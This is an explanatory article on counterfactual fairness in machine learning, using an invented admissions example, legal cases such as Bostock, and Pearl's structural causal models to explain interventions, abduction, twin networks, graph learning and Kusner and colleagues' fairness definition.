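# Structural causal models and counterfactuals in algorithmic fairness

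## What is a counterfactual question about fairness?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some fact been different. In algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat people, the usual counterfactual question is whether a decision about one person would have been the same had her race, sex or some similar characteristic been different. Courts used a version of this question before computer scientists did. Since 2017, researchers have based formal definitions of fairness on it, using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes.

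Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, use the example of Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects. We can make the question of whether the university rejected her because she is Latina more precise by asking whether this sentence is true: "If Nora had not been Latina, the university would have accepted her." The "if" clause, which states the supposed change, is the antecedent, and the rest, which states the result, is the consequent. If the sentence is true, being Latina made the difference between acceptance and rejection. If it is false, something else was enough to keep her out, though the decision may still have been a bad one.

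Race is the protected attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which decisions should not wrongly depend. Researchers write it *A*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and other laws protect different sets of attributes. Someone has to choose the protected attributes before the mathematics begins. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls this choice a value judgement that nobody should leave to an automated procedure.

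The legal version of the question shows why it is about individuals. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), a US federal appeals court considered the case of Cathy Carson, a white worker who claimed race discrimination after a white supervisor fired her and another white worker replaced her. She lost for lack of evidence, but the court said that her replacement's race did not settle the matter. It held that the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same." The court imagined an employer who keeps black workers ranked in the top quarter of the staff and white workers ranked in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile would lose a job that a white worker of equal rank would keep, and this would be discrimination even if the employer then hired another black worker.

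### The three steps, and why the first matters most

Kasirzadeh and Smart give a recipe for evaluating any counterfactual:

1. Determine which facts stay fixed.
2. Vary the antecedent.
3. Determine the influence of that variation on the consequent.

The answer depends almost entirely on the first step of this recipe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the university accepts everyone who scores at least 70 on an entrance test, and that Nora scored 66. Suppose also that segregated housing has concentrated Latino families in her part of the city, where the school does little to prepare pupils for the test. If Nora had been white, her family would probably have lived elsewhere, and at a better school she would have scored 73.

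If Nora's race changes but her score stays fixed, the university rejects her, because it considers only her score. If her address, school and score also change as they would have with her race, the university accepts her. We could also keep her address and school fixed but allow that teachers would have expected more of a white pupil, which might have raised her score to 68, still too low for admission. Each of these answers the question of whether Nora would have got in had her race been different.

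Read literally, the formula in *Carson* holds the score fixed. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the best-known causal definition, holds fixed only what the protected attribute does not cause, so Nora's address, school and score may all change. Both readings are legitimate. With the score fixed, the question is what the university did with the file it received, and letting the score change adds the question of how race had shaped that file beforehand. A person can reasonably care about one and not the other, or hold the university responsible for only one.

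The second step can also hide a choice, because "not Latina" does not specify what Nora would have been instead. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, illustrate the problem with a driver who hits a child while going 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone. The child would have escaped injury if the driver had been going 25, but not if the driver had been going 70. Negligence law settles which speed to use for the comparison, because it requires drivers to keep to the limit. There is no comparable rule for "not Latina". Kusner and colleagues deal with this by requiring the prediction to stay the same for every value the attribute can take, so a comparison with white applicants alone would not be enough.

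The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) shows how much these choices can matter. Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county soon after he joined a gay softball league, and the Court had to decide whether firing a man for being gay is discrimination because of sex. The majority applied the legal "but-for" test, which means changing one fact, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the outcome changes. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann compare the majority's reasoning with Justice Alito's dissent, which nominally used the same test. The majority changed the employee's sex and kept his attraction to men, which gives a straight woman. The employer would not have fired her, so sex made the difference. Alito also changed the employee's sex but kept the attraction to the same sex, which gives a lesbian. The employer would have fired her too, so sex made no difference.

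Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that no causal test can define discrimination by itself, because a court needs a view of how the employer should have treated people before it can say which alternative matters. They seem right that the test cannot determine which facts to hold fixed. But once those facts and the contrast are specified, whether the employer would have fired the lesbian employee is a question about that employer rather than the judge's preferences, and the judge can get it wrong. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann accept this.

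Two theories describe how to answer a counterfactual question. The first, developed by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, compares the actual world with the most similar possible worlds in which the antecedent is true. The second, developed by Judea Pearl and by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, computes the answer from a causal model. Most work on counterfactual fairness uses the second.

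### Criteria that contain no counterfactual

Many well-known fairness criteria do not use causal models or counterfactuals. Here *Y* is the outcome that a university or lender wants to predict, such as graduating or repaying a loan, and *Ŷ* is the prediction or decision. For both, 1 is the favorable value. The variable *A* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

- **Fairness through unawareness:** the decision procedure does not use *A* as an input.
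- **Demographic parity:** predictions are statistically independent of *A*, so that P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1).
- **Equality of opportunity:** among people who would in fact succeed, both groups have the same chance of a favorable decision, so that P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the last of these because of problems with the other two. Unawareness fails because other inputs can reveal the attribute, as Nora's address can reveal her race to a program that isn't given it. Demographic parity allows a lender to approve qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

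A simpler objection to demographic parity is that a university could satisfy it exactly and still have rejected Nora for being Latina, if it accepted another Latina applicant in her place. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction with a university admissions example, in which parity constrains groups, while the counterfactual criterion compares each applicant with herself under another sex.

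Hardt and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better statistic could close the gap, and their argument applies to their own criterion, equality of opportunity, as much as to its rivals. They describe two ways in which a score might arise. In one, the score adds together a person's financial record and a term for her group, which looks like profiling. In the other, the score is simply her wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines how likely she is to repay. They choose the numbers so that outcome, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. In each, about 88 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other have the favorable outcome. Any test that uses only outcome, group and score must therefore give the same result in both cases, and equality of opportunity is violated to the same degree in each.

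A counterfactual question distinguishes the profiling score from the wealth score. If a borrower had belonged to the other group but had the same finances, her profiling score would be different, because it includes a group term, while her wealth score would be the same. But the question helps only someone who already knows which of the two stories is true. Hardt and colleagues point out that even adding the individual features to the data brings little further insight unless one interprets them or makes causal assumptions about them.

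### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) gives a general account of why this happens, sorting questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

Association is the lowest level. It covers questions such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The answer is a conditional probability, P(*y* | *x*), and sales records are enough to estimate it. The next level is intervention, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its price. Pearl writes this as P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that someone sets the value of *x* instead of just observing it. An experiment can answer this kind of question, but old sales records can't, because other market conditions may also have been different when the price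 was high.

Counterfactuals are at the top of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Suppose Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. What would he be earning had he finished? Pearl writes such a quantity as P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that the outcome would have been *y* under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually occurred. Experiments can't answer the question because the supposed *x* contradicts the observed *x*′. A trial can compare people who finish college with people who don't, but it can't show what Joe himself would have earned had he finished.

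The gap between a university's acceptance rates for Latina and white applicants is an association. Asking how those rates would change if the university dropped its entrance test is a question about an intervention. Nora's question, like Joe's, is counterfactual.

A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions at the lower levels, but information from a lower level is not in general enough to answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all structural causal models (all except a set of measure zero), data from one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined.

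Silva puts demographic parity on the first level of the ladder and counterfactual fairness on the third, in reply to a published claim that the two are equivalent. He argues that for a predictor that satisfies parity, a critic can generally construct a causal model that fits all the data and under which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses the same ladder as a practical guide, ranking causal definitions of fairness by how hard they are to apply. The counterfactual question is closer to what Nora wants to know, but it requires assumptions that the admissions data do not contain.

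### Two difficulties

Nora's hypothetical 73 came from a story about housing, schools and teachers. A different story would have produced a different number, and a spreadsheet of applicants doesn't directly show which story is right. This difficulty of knowing the causal model is common in practice. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs, the diagrams of which variables affect which, are rarely available, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) studies uncertainty about the graph. Some researchers use methods that don't need a causal model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that neutralizes stand-ins for protected attributes in the input to a hiring program and records whether the decision changes. The tool requires only the ability to run the program, but it answers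 a narrower question. It would show whether Nora lost her place because the program used such stand-ins, but not how she came to score 66.

The other difficulty is that the meaning of the antecedent, "if Nora had been white", is disputed. Nobody can change Nora's race, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that the supposition is even coherent on the more plausible accounts of what race is. This problem is separate from not knowing the outcome. Doctors often do not know how a patient would have fared on a higher dose, but they do know what giving her one would have involved. A researcher who knew every fact about how housing, schooling and test scores work in Nora's city would still have to say whether supposing that Nora was white meant supposing different parents, a different complexion, or only a different box ticked on the form.

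## How does a structural causal model answer a counterfactual?

A structural causal model puts equations in place of a story like the one behind Nora's hypothetical 73, so that people who accept the same equations will calculate the same answer. Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, define the model as a triple (*U*, *V*, *F*):

- *V* is the set of observable variables, such as a test score.
- *U* is a set of background variables, which are unobserved factors that no variable in *V* causes.
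- *F* is a set of functions, one for each variable in *V*. Each function gives the variable's value from its direct causes in *V* and from the background variables that affect it.

Researchers call the resulting equations structural equations. Here is a small model of an admissions office, with invented numbers. The protected attribute *A* is 0 or 1, *S* is an applicant's test score, and *D* is the decision score the office uses to rank applicants.

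*S* = 60 − 10*A* + *U*

*D* = *S* − 3*A*

Nothing in the model causes *A*, so the equation for *A* depends only on a separate background factor. The *U* in the equation for *S* stands for everything apart from *A* that affects the test score, such as preparation and luck. An applicant with *A* = 1 loses 10 points on the test, and the office deducts another 3 when it makes its decision.

A structural equation always has the effect on the left of the equals sign and its causes on the right. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines describe a device that takes in two voltages, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and outputs their sum, *X*₃. Both *X*₃ = *X*₁ + *X*₂ and *X*₂ = *X*₃ − *X*₁ are true of the device, but only the first is a structural equation, because the output doesn't cause the input.

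We draw the model's graph by adding an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. In the admissions model, the arrows run from *A* to *S*, from *A* to *D* and from *S* to *D*. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and the variables it affects, directly or through others, are called its descendants, so *S* and *D* are both descendants of *A*. The models discussed here have no loops, so no variable is its own cause. The graph contains less information than the equations, because it would look the same whether *A* lowered an applicant's test score by 2 points or raised it by 10.

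### Intervention

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a set value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The height of the flame depends on the gas level and on whether someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high, the meat comes out well done. Now suppose someone sets the flame to low regardless of the gas and the igniter, perhaps by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. In the model, we replace the flame's equation with "Flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas stays on high, because the change affects only the flame's descendants.

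Someone who walked up to the grill and saw a low flame would suspect that the gas was low, but the person who set the flame learns nothing about the gas from it. Similarly, an officer who sees a test score of 72 may have some evidence that the applicant's *A* is 0, if high scores are more common among applicants with *A* = 0. But if a coach raises an applicant's score to 72, her *A* does not change. An applicant with *A* = 1 whose score we set to 72 still loses 3 points at the office and gets *D* = 69.

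Kusner and colleagues describe an intervention as an outside agent forcing a value on a variable, as an experimenter does in a randomized trial. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, any causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way can count as an intervention, even if no human is involved. So we can write the equation *A* = 0 even though nobody can change an applicant's race, but this doesn't settle what the equation would mean.

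### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose an applicant has *A* = 1 and scored 62 on the test, so her decision score is 62 − 3 = 59. What would her decision score have been if *A* had been 0? Pearl's method has three steps.

1. **Abduction:** use the known facts to work out the background variables. Since 62 = 60 − 10 + *U*, her *U* is 12.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for *A* with *A* = 0.
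3. **Prediction:** solve the altered equations with the same *U*. Her test score becomes 60 + 12 = 72, and with no deduction her decision score is also 72.

She would have had 72 instead of 59. Of the 13 points, 10 come from the test and 3 from the office's deduction.

These steps correspond to Kasirzadeh and Smart's recipe. Action varies the antecedent, and prediction determines how that variation affects the consequent. Abduction is only part of determining which facts stay fixed, because it finds the value of *U* but doesn't determine that *U* should be held fixed. Whoever drew the arrow from *A* to *S* decided that, since the arrow allows the test score to change when *A* does.

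The model also works for the reading in *Carson*, which holds the score fixed. Intervening to set *A* to 0 and *S* to 62 gives a decision score of 62, so the difference is now only 3 points.

The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) uses the three-step procedure to define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model. The model contains no separate fact against which to check the counterfactual score of 72, so the number is only as good as the equations. It also depends on how the background variables enter them. If *U* multiplied the score instead of adding to it, so that *S* = (60 − 10*A*) × *U*, our applicant would have *U* = 1.24 and a counterfactual test score of 74.4.

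Abduction was easy in this example because *U* is an added term. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), which studies how people could reverse an unfavorable decision, works through a four-variable model of this kind. Each background value is the variable's value minus the part its causes account for, so a complete record of a person determines every background value exactly.

Often the record is incomplete, and abduction then gives a probability for each possible value of *U*. Suppose the office kept only the information that our applicant scored somewhere in the 60s. Suppose also that the only values of *U* that would put her there are 12 and 17, and that 12 is twice as common as 17. Her *U* is then 12 with probability 2/3 and 17 with probability 1/3. Setting *A* to 0 gives a decision score of 72 with probability 2/3 and 77 with probability 1/3. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded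 Reasoning* (2026) states the general rule, which for a background variable with separate values is:

P(*D*₍*A*←0₎ = *d* | *e*) = Σ over *u* of **1**{*D*₍*A*←0₎(*u*) = *d*} × P(*u* | *e*)

Here *e* is the evidence about the person, and *D*₍*A*←0₎(*u*) is the decision score that the altered equations give when the background variable equals *u*. The term in braces is 1 when its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. The rule therefore adds the probabilities of all the background values that would have led to the result *d*.

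*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the same procedure can answer the simpler questions on Pearl's ladder. Without the action step, it gives an ordinary conditional probability, which belongs to the level of association. Without the abduction step, it gives the effect of an intervention across the population. If *U* averages 0 among all applicants, setting everyone's *A* to 0 gives an average decision score of 60. Our applicant's counterfactual score is 72 because the abduction step used what we knew about her.

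### The twin network

In 1994 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced the twin network, which allows the whole calculation to be done in a single graph. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one. We first make a second copy of the observable variables, marked with asterisks. In the admissions model, *A*, *S* and *D* describe what happened, and *A*\*, *S*\* and *D*\* describe what would have happened. Both copies share the same background variables, so a single *U* has arrows to both *S* and *S*\*. We then delete any arrows into *A*\*, set *A*\* to 0, enter the evidence in the factual copy, and compute the probability of each value of *D*\*.

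The answer is about this applicant because both copies of the model share *U*. From her actual score of 62 and *A* = 1, we can infer that *U* is 12, which makes *S*\* 72. If each copy had its own independent *U*, her actual score would be no help in estimating *S*\*, and the best estimate would be the population average of 60.

Kusner and colleagues use a twin network for a model in which a protected attribute affects whether a person has a job, which affects whether she defaults on a loan. The two background variables are the applicant's qualifications and whether the employer is prejudiced. A qualified applicant who meets a prejudiced employer gets the job in one copy of the network but not in the other, while her qualifications and the employer's prejudice are the same in both. Background variables can therefore include facts about other people, and in this model the applicant meets the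 same employer in the counterfactual.

Twin networks also let software written to compute ordinary conditional probabilities handle counterfactuals. The time such software needs depends heavily on a graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that a twin network's treewidth is at most twice that of the original graph, plus one, which limits the extra computation. This result assumes that the model is fully specified, so it covers the difficulty of the calculation but not the difficulty of finding the right equations.

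### Comparing people with the same record

It is tempting to answer our applicant's question by finding someone with *A* = 0 and the same test score. Kusner and colleagues show why this gives the wrong answer, using a model with one equation:

*X* = *A* + *U*

The prediction is *λU*, where *λ* is nonzero. If *λ* = 2, then among people with *X* = 5, those with *A* = 1 must have *U* = 4 and a prediction of 8, while those with *A* = 0 must have *U* = 5 and a prediction of 10. The comparison at *X* = 5 would show this difference of 2 even if an experimenter had assigned *A* at random.

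Changing *A* to 0 for one person with *A* = 1 and *X* = 5 leaves her *U* at 4, so her *X* falls to 4 and her prediction stays at 8. The comparison across people found a difference because it matched people on *X*, which *A* affects, and so compared people with different values of *U*.

In the admissions model, the same mistake makes the effect look too small. An applicant with *A* = 0 who scored 62 has *U* = 2 and a decision score of 62. Our applicant also scored 62, but her *U* is 12 because she reached that score despite a 10-point disadvantage. Comparing the two gives a gap of 3 points, but the counterfactual gap is 13. The matched comparison does correctly measure the office's deduction on its own.

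### Predicting from graphs and learning them from data

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines used the same kind of graph for a different purpose. They wanted to predict the effects of a policy from data about a population in which nobody had yet carried it out, even when the graph was unknown. Their method depends on two assumptions that connect graphs to probabilities.

The **causal Markov condition** is the assumption that each variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of every other variable in the graph except its descendants. Suppose a child catches chicken pox at daycare and later gets a rash. Once we know she is infected, learning where she was exposed doesn't help us predict the rash. Under this condition, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of one term for each variable, P(variable | its direct causes).

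The condition applies only when the graph includes every common cause of its variables. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an example that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903. In it, half of all fathers and sons have a trait, as do 10 percent of mothers and daughters, and nobody inherits it. If we pool the two sets of records, 43 percent of the children of parents with the trait have it, compared with 30 percent of all children, so the trait seems to run in families until we add sex to the graph. Spirtes and colleagues also prove that the condition must hold when each effect is a function of its causes and of independent background factors, so a structural causal model with independent background variables always satisfies it.

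If the graph is known, the condition is enough to predict the effect of a policy. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a smoking ban in a population where drinking affects smoking, and both affect cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population drinks but only 20 percent of non-smokers do. Among non-smokers, 10 percent of drinkers and 2 percent of non-drinkers get cancer, so the overall cancer rate among current non-smokers is 3.6 percent. If a ban stopped everyone from smoking, half of all non-smokers would be drinkers, and the rate would be 6 percent. The calculation replaces the term for smoking and keeps the terms for drinking and cancer. Spirtes and colleagues prove the general form of this result as the Manipulation Theorem.

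The prediction requires knowing that the ban would work completely and would not change how much people drink, neither of which is in the data. It can also fail when people's outcomes depend on one another. Spirtes and colleagues describe a study that found more deaths among the occupants of smaller cars. Others used it to argue that making all cars smaller would cause more deaths, but the danger of a small car depends on the size of the other cars on the road. Applicants' outcomes also depend on one another when admissions places are limited. Raising one applicant's decision score from 59 to 72 might win her a place, but raising everyone's by 13 points would not change who gets in.

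To learn an unknown graph, Spirtes and colleagues need a second assumption, **faithfulness**, which means that the data contain only the independences that the Markov condition implies for the graph. This rules out cases in which two effects exactly cancel. Suppose the admissions office added 10 points for applicants with *A* = 1 instead of deducting 3, so that *D* = *S* + 10*A*. The bonus would exactly offset their disadvantage on the test, and *D* would equal 60 + *U* for everyone. If *U* is independent of *A*, then *D* would be too, even though *A* affects *D* through both the test score and the bonus.

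Their best-known method for learning graphs, the PC algorithm, works by elimination:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given some of their neighbors in the graph, starting with the smallest sets of neighbors.
3. Find each chain *X* – *Y* – *Z* in which *X* and *Z* have no line between them. If *Y* was not among the variables that made *X* and *Z* independent, point both arrows at *Y*.
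4. Add any further arrows that follow from those already drawn.

The algorithm often returns a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. In the original admissions model, any two of *A*, *S* and *D* depend on each other, whether or not we hold the third fixed. The algorithm would connect all three variables without giving the edges a direction, and we would need outside knowledge, such as the fact that the test comes before the decision, to add the arrows.

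With the 10-point bonus, the algorithm would make a worse mistake and conclude that the office's decision causes the test score. It would find *A* and *D* independent, remove the line between them, and point both remaining arrows at *S*. Spirtes and colleagues regard faithfulness as the normal relation between causes and probabilities, and an exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in nature. But it is much less strange in a decision rule designed to offset a disadvantage, so the faithfulness assumption deserves more suspicion in fairness research than in most other fields.

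### What a graph leaves out

Both approaches use graphs without loops, rely on the Markov condition, and represent an intervention as a change to one mechanism that leaves the others unchanged. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues, whose own work dates from 1993, trace the theory of interventions to Strotz and Wold in 1960. Answering a question about one person, however, requires more than a graph and its associated probabilities.

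In *Introduction to Causal Inference*, Spirtes (2010) considers how many heart attacks there would have been among people who did not drink red wine moderately, had they done so. Those people may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect their hearts, so the answer must combine what they actually did with what they would have done. Spirtes notes that this takes several copies of the graph when common causes are unmeasured.

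Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper reissued in 2013, show that probabilities alone do not settle a counterfactual question. In their example, Ann's presence at a party affects whether Bob goes. When Ann goes, Bob goes 90 percent of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90 percent of the time. Tonight neither of them is there, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

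Suppose Bob misses parties that Ann attends only when he is ill or busy. His absence tonight is then little evidence that he is ill or busy, since he would probably have stayed home without Ann anyway, and the probability that he would have come if Ann had is about 90 percent. Suppose instead that he misses those parties only when he is angry with Ann, and that when he is angry he does the opposite of whatever she does. Ann stayed home tonight, so if Bob were angry, he would have come. He didn't come, so he isn't angry, and the probability that he would have come if Ann had is 100 percent. Both stories have the same graph, with one arrow from Ann to Bob, and the same conditional probabilities.

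The two stories differ in their functional equations, which state what Bob would do in each situation given his background condition. Balke and Pearl reduce that condition to four types: Bob never goes, always goes, does what Ann does, or does the opposite. Answering the counterfactual also requires Bob's type to be the same in the actual and counterfactual cases, because otherwise tonight's evidence about him would have no bearing on what he would have done.

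Spirtes and colleagues use both ingredients when they discuss the statistician Donald Rubin, who gives each individual a separate outcome for every possible treatment. They compare these outcomes to the fragility of a glass vase, which is fragile even if nobody strikes it. To calculate the outcomes, they take the equation *Y* = *X* + *U*, keep each individual's *U*, and force a new value on *X*. Someone with *X* = 2 and *U* = 1 has *Y* = 3, and would have *Y* = 2 if *X* were forced to be 1. This is the same calculation as Pearl's, and it works because they supplied an equation, which their methods for learning graphs do not generally provide.

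### Modularity

All of these calculations rely on modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can be changed without changing the others. In a structural causal model, this means we can replace the equation for any variable *Vᵢ* with *Vᵢ* = *v*, for any value *v*, while every other function in *F* and every background value stays the same.

In our applicant's case, abduction relies only on the equations as they stand. We first need modularity in the action step, where we change only the equation for *A*. The prediction step then reuses the original equations *S* = 60 − 10*A* + *U* and *D* = *S* − 3*A*, along with the value *U* = 12. Suppose setting *A* to 0 would also have made the test harder for her, so that her score followed *S* = 55 − 10*A* + *U*. Her test score and decision score would then both have been 67, and the calculated answer of 72 would be wrong. The Manipulation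 Theorem relies on a similar assumption when it keeps the terms for drinking and cancer after a smoking ban.

Real systems do not always allow such separate changes. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a car, whose motor turns the wheels when the driver presses the gas pedal. When the car rolls downhill, the wheels turn the motor. A model of normal driving has an arrow from the motor to the wheels, so according to the model, an intervention that turned the wheels would not affect the motor. In fact, the motor would move.

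Modularity is the assumption that the same equations would hold for someone whose *A* had been changed by an intervention. It could be false even if the equations fit every applicant's records perfectly, because the records only show how *S* and *D* depend on *A* and *U* among people whose *A* arose in the usual way. Critics of counterfactual fairness deny that modularity holds for race.

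## What does counterfactual fairness require of a predictor?

If a model's equations are right and modularity holds, we can calculate what a prediction about someone would have been had her protected attribute been different. Counterfactual fairness requires that it would have been the same. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor *Ŷ* counterfactually fair if, for any features *x* and attribute *a* that a person might have,

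P(*Ŷ*₍*A*←*a*₎(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*₍*A*←*a*′₎(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every value *a*′ that the attribute can take. The symbols have these meanings:

- *X* stands for the person's observed features other than *A*. In the admissions model, the only one is the test score *S*.
- *a* is her actual attribute, and *a*′ is the one we suppose she had instead.
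- *U* stands for the background variables, whose values we may know only as probabilities.
- *Ŷ*₍*A*←*a*′₎(*U*) is the prediction she would get after an intervention sets *A* to *a*′ and we recalculate everything that depends on *A*.

Both sides have the same facts to the right of the bar, the features and attribute she actually has. We use those facts once, in the abduction step, to learn about her background variables. Setting *A* to the value it already has changes nothing, so the left side describes the prediction she really gets. The right side describes the prediction she would have got with *a*′. Silva, who co-wrote the definition, explains that they put *A* and *X* in the condition to make clear that a fair predictor may use both.

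In the admissions model, the predictor *Ŷ* is the office's decision score *D*. For our applicant with *A* = 1 and a test score of 62, the left side gives *D* = 59 with certainty and the right side gives *D* = 72 with certainty, so *D* is not counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues reject the easier requirement that only the average prediction be the same whether we set everyone's *A* to 0 or to 1. Their reason is that a predictor could meet it while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favor of the other half.

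The definition compares probabilities, so it allows some differences due to chance. Suppose an office broke ties by tossing a coin, with a separate toss in the counterfactual case. An applicant might win one toss and lose the other, but her chances would be equal, so the office would satisfy the definition. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) criticizes the definition as ambiguous between this kind of requirement and a stricter one, in which the prediction must be the same for each value of *U*. Silva replies that the capital *U* denotes a random variable, and that the two versions differ only in cases of no practical interest. The dispute doesn't matter for a predictor that calculates its answer from the record without randomness, because the left side of the definition then assigns probability 1 to a single prediction, and the right side must assign probability 1 to the same prediction.

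### What stays fixed

Descriptions of counterfactual fairness often misstate what the comparison holds constant. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as a comparison with a world in which the person belongs to another group, "while keeping all other non-protected attributes constant." *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a related score as the fraction of people whose predicted labels would change if their demographic information changed, "keeping all other factors fixed." Read literally, both phrases would keep our applicant's test score at 62.

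Under the definition, only the things that *A* does not cause stay fixed, so her test score rises to 72.

This mistake makes the criterion far too easy to satisfy, because any predictor that ignored *A* would pass if all other inputs stayed the same. The office could drop its 3-point deduction, rank applicants by test score alone, and call the result counterfactually fair. This ranking fails under the actual definition because our applicant's score would be 62 in one case and 72 in the other.

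In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) give a moral reason for letting the test score change. They argue that it is unfair for people to have different outcomes because of factors outside their control, such as their perceived race or where they were born. These factors also affect people indirectly, through their schooling and scores, so a rule that covered only the direct use of race would miss much of the unfairness.

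### Building a predictor that passes

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of *A*, meaning variables that *A* does not affect either directly or through other variables. The proof follows the three steps of the counterfactual calculation.

1. Abduction gives the same probabilities for *U* on both sides, because both sides contain the same facts about the person.
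2. Action replaces only the equation for *A*. The equation for *W* does not contain *A*, and neither do the equations for the causes of *W*.
3. Prediction therefore gives *W* the same value for each value of *U*, whether we set *A* to *a* or to *a*′.

A function of such variables also keeps its value, so the two sides of the definition are equal.

Background variables are never descendants of *A*, so the office could use any function of *U*. Suppose it ranks applicants by 60 + *U*. Our applicant gets 72, and she would also have got 72 with *A* = 0.

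The office can't observe *U*, but it can calculate it from the record, since *U* = *S* − 60 + 10*A*. The fair score is therefore *S* + 10*A*. Its inputs are the protected attribute and one of that attribute's descendants, but it is still counterfactually fair because the 10*A* it adds cancels the effect of *A* on *S*. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A predictor may take descendants of *A* as inputs if *A* has no total effect on the prediction, although Kusner and colleagues point out that in general it will have one.

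Silva describes another fair predictor, which combines the scores a person would have under each value of the attribute. Our applicant would score 62 with *A* = 1 and 72 with *A* = 0, so her average is 67. She has the same pair of scores whichever group she belongs to, so changing *A* does not change the average.

### The red car

A fair predictor may have to use the protected attribute, as *S* + 10*A* does. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can see the color of a customer's car but not how aggressive she is.

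Suppose that *X* measures how red a customer's car is, *U* measures her aggressiveness, and *Y* is her accident rate, with these invented equations:

*X* = *A* + *U*

*Y* = 2*U*

Suppose also that *U* is independent of *A* and has three times the variance of *A*. If the insurer omits race and fits a line predicting *Y* from *X*, the slope is 2 × 3/(1 + 3) = 1.5. Having *A* = 1 instead of 0 raises *X* by 1 and therefore raises the predicted accident rate by 1.5, even though race has no effect on accidents. If the insurer includes race, the best linear prediction is 2*X* − 2*A*, which equals 2*U*. The negative term removes the part of the car's color that race explains, so the prediction does not change with *A*.

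Ordinary regression works here only because race has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues contrast the insurer with a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Housing is segregated, so race affects where people live, and neighborhoods with more police have more arrests. Race therefore affects the recorded outcome, and a regression on neighborhood and race would reproduce that effect. The city would have to model how enforcement differs between neighborhoods and base its predictions on the background factors instead.

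By the same reasoning, some perfect predictors are not counterfactually fair. In the earlier loan example, prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants, so some customers who default would have repaid if they had belonged to another group. A bank that predicted every default correctly would therefore not be counterfactually fair.

### Three levels of assumption and one algorithm

To use background variables, we need a model that tells us about them. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest:

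- **Level 1** uses only observed variables that are not descendants of *A*. We need to know which variables these are, but nothing else about the causal structure. Often there are few or none.
- **Level 2** adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, chosen on the basis of expertise in the field. They affect the observed variables but do not completely determine them, so a person's record gives only probabilities for her hidden values.
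- **Level 3** assumes a deterministic model in which the record determines each background value. In an additive model, for example, each observed variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, and the predictor uses the error terms.

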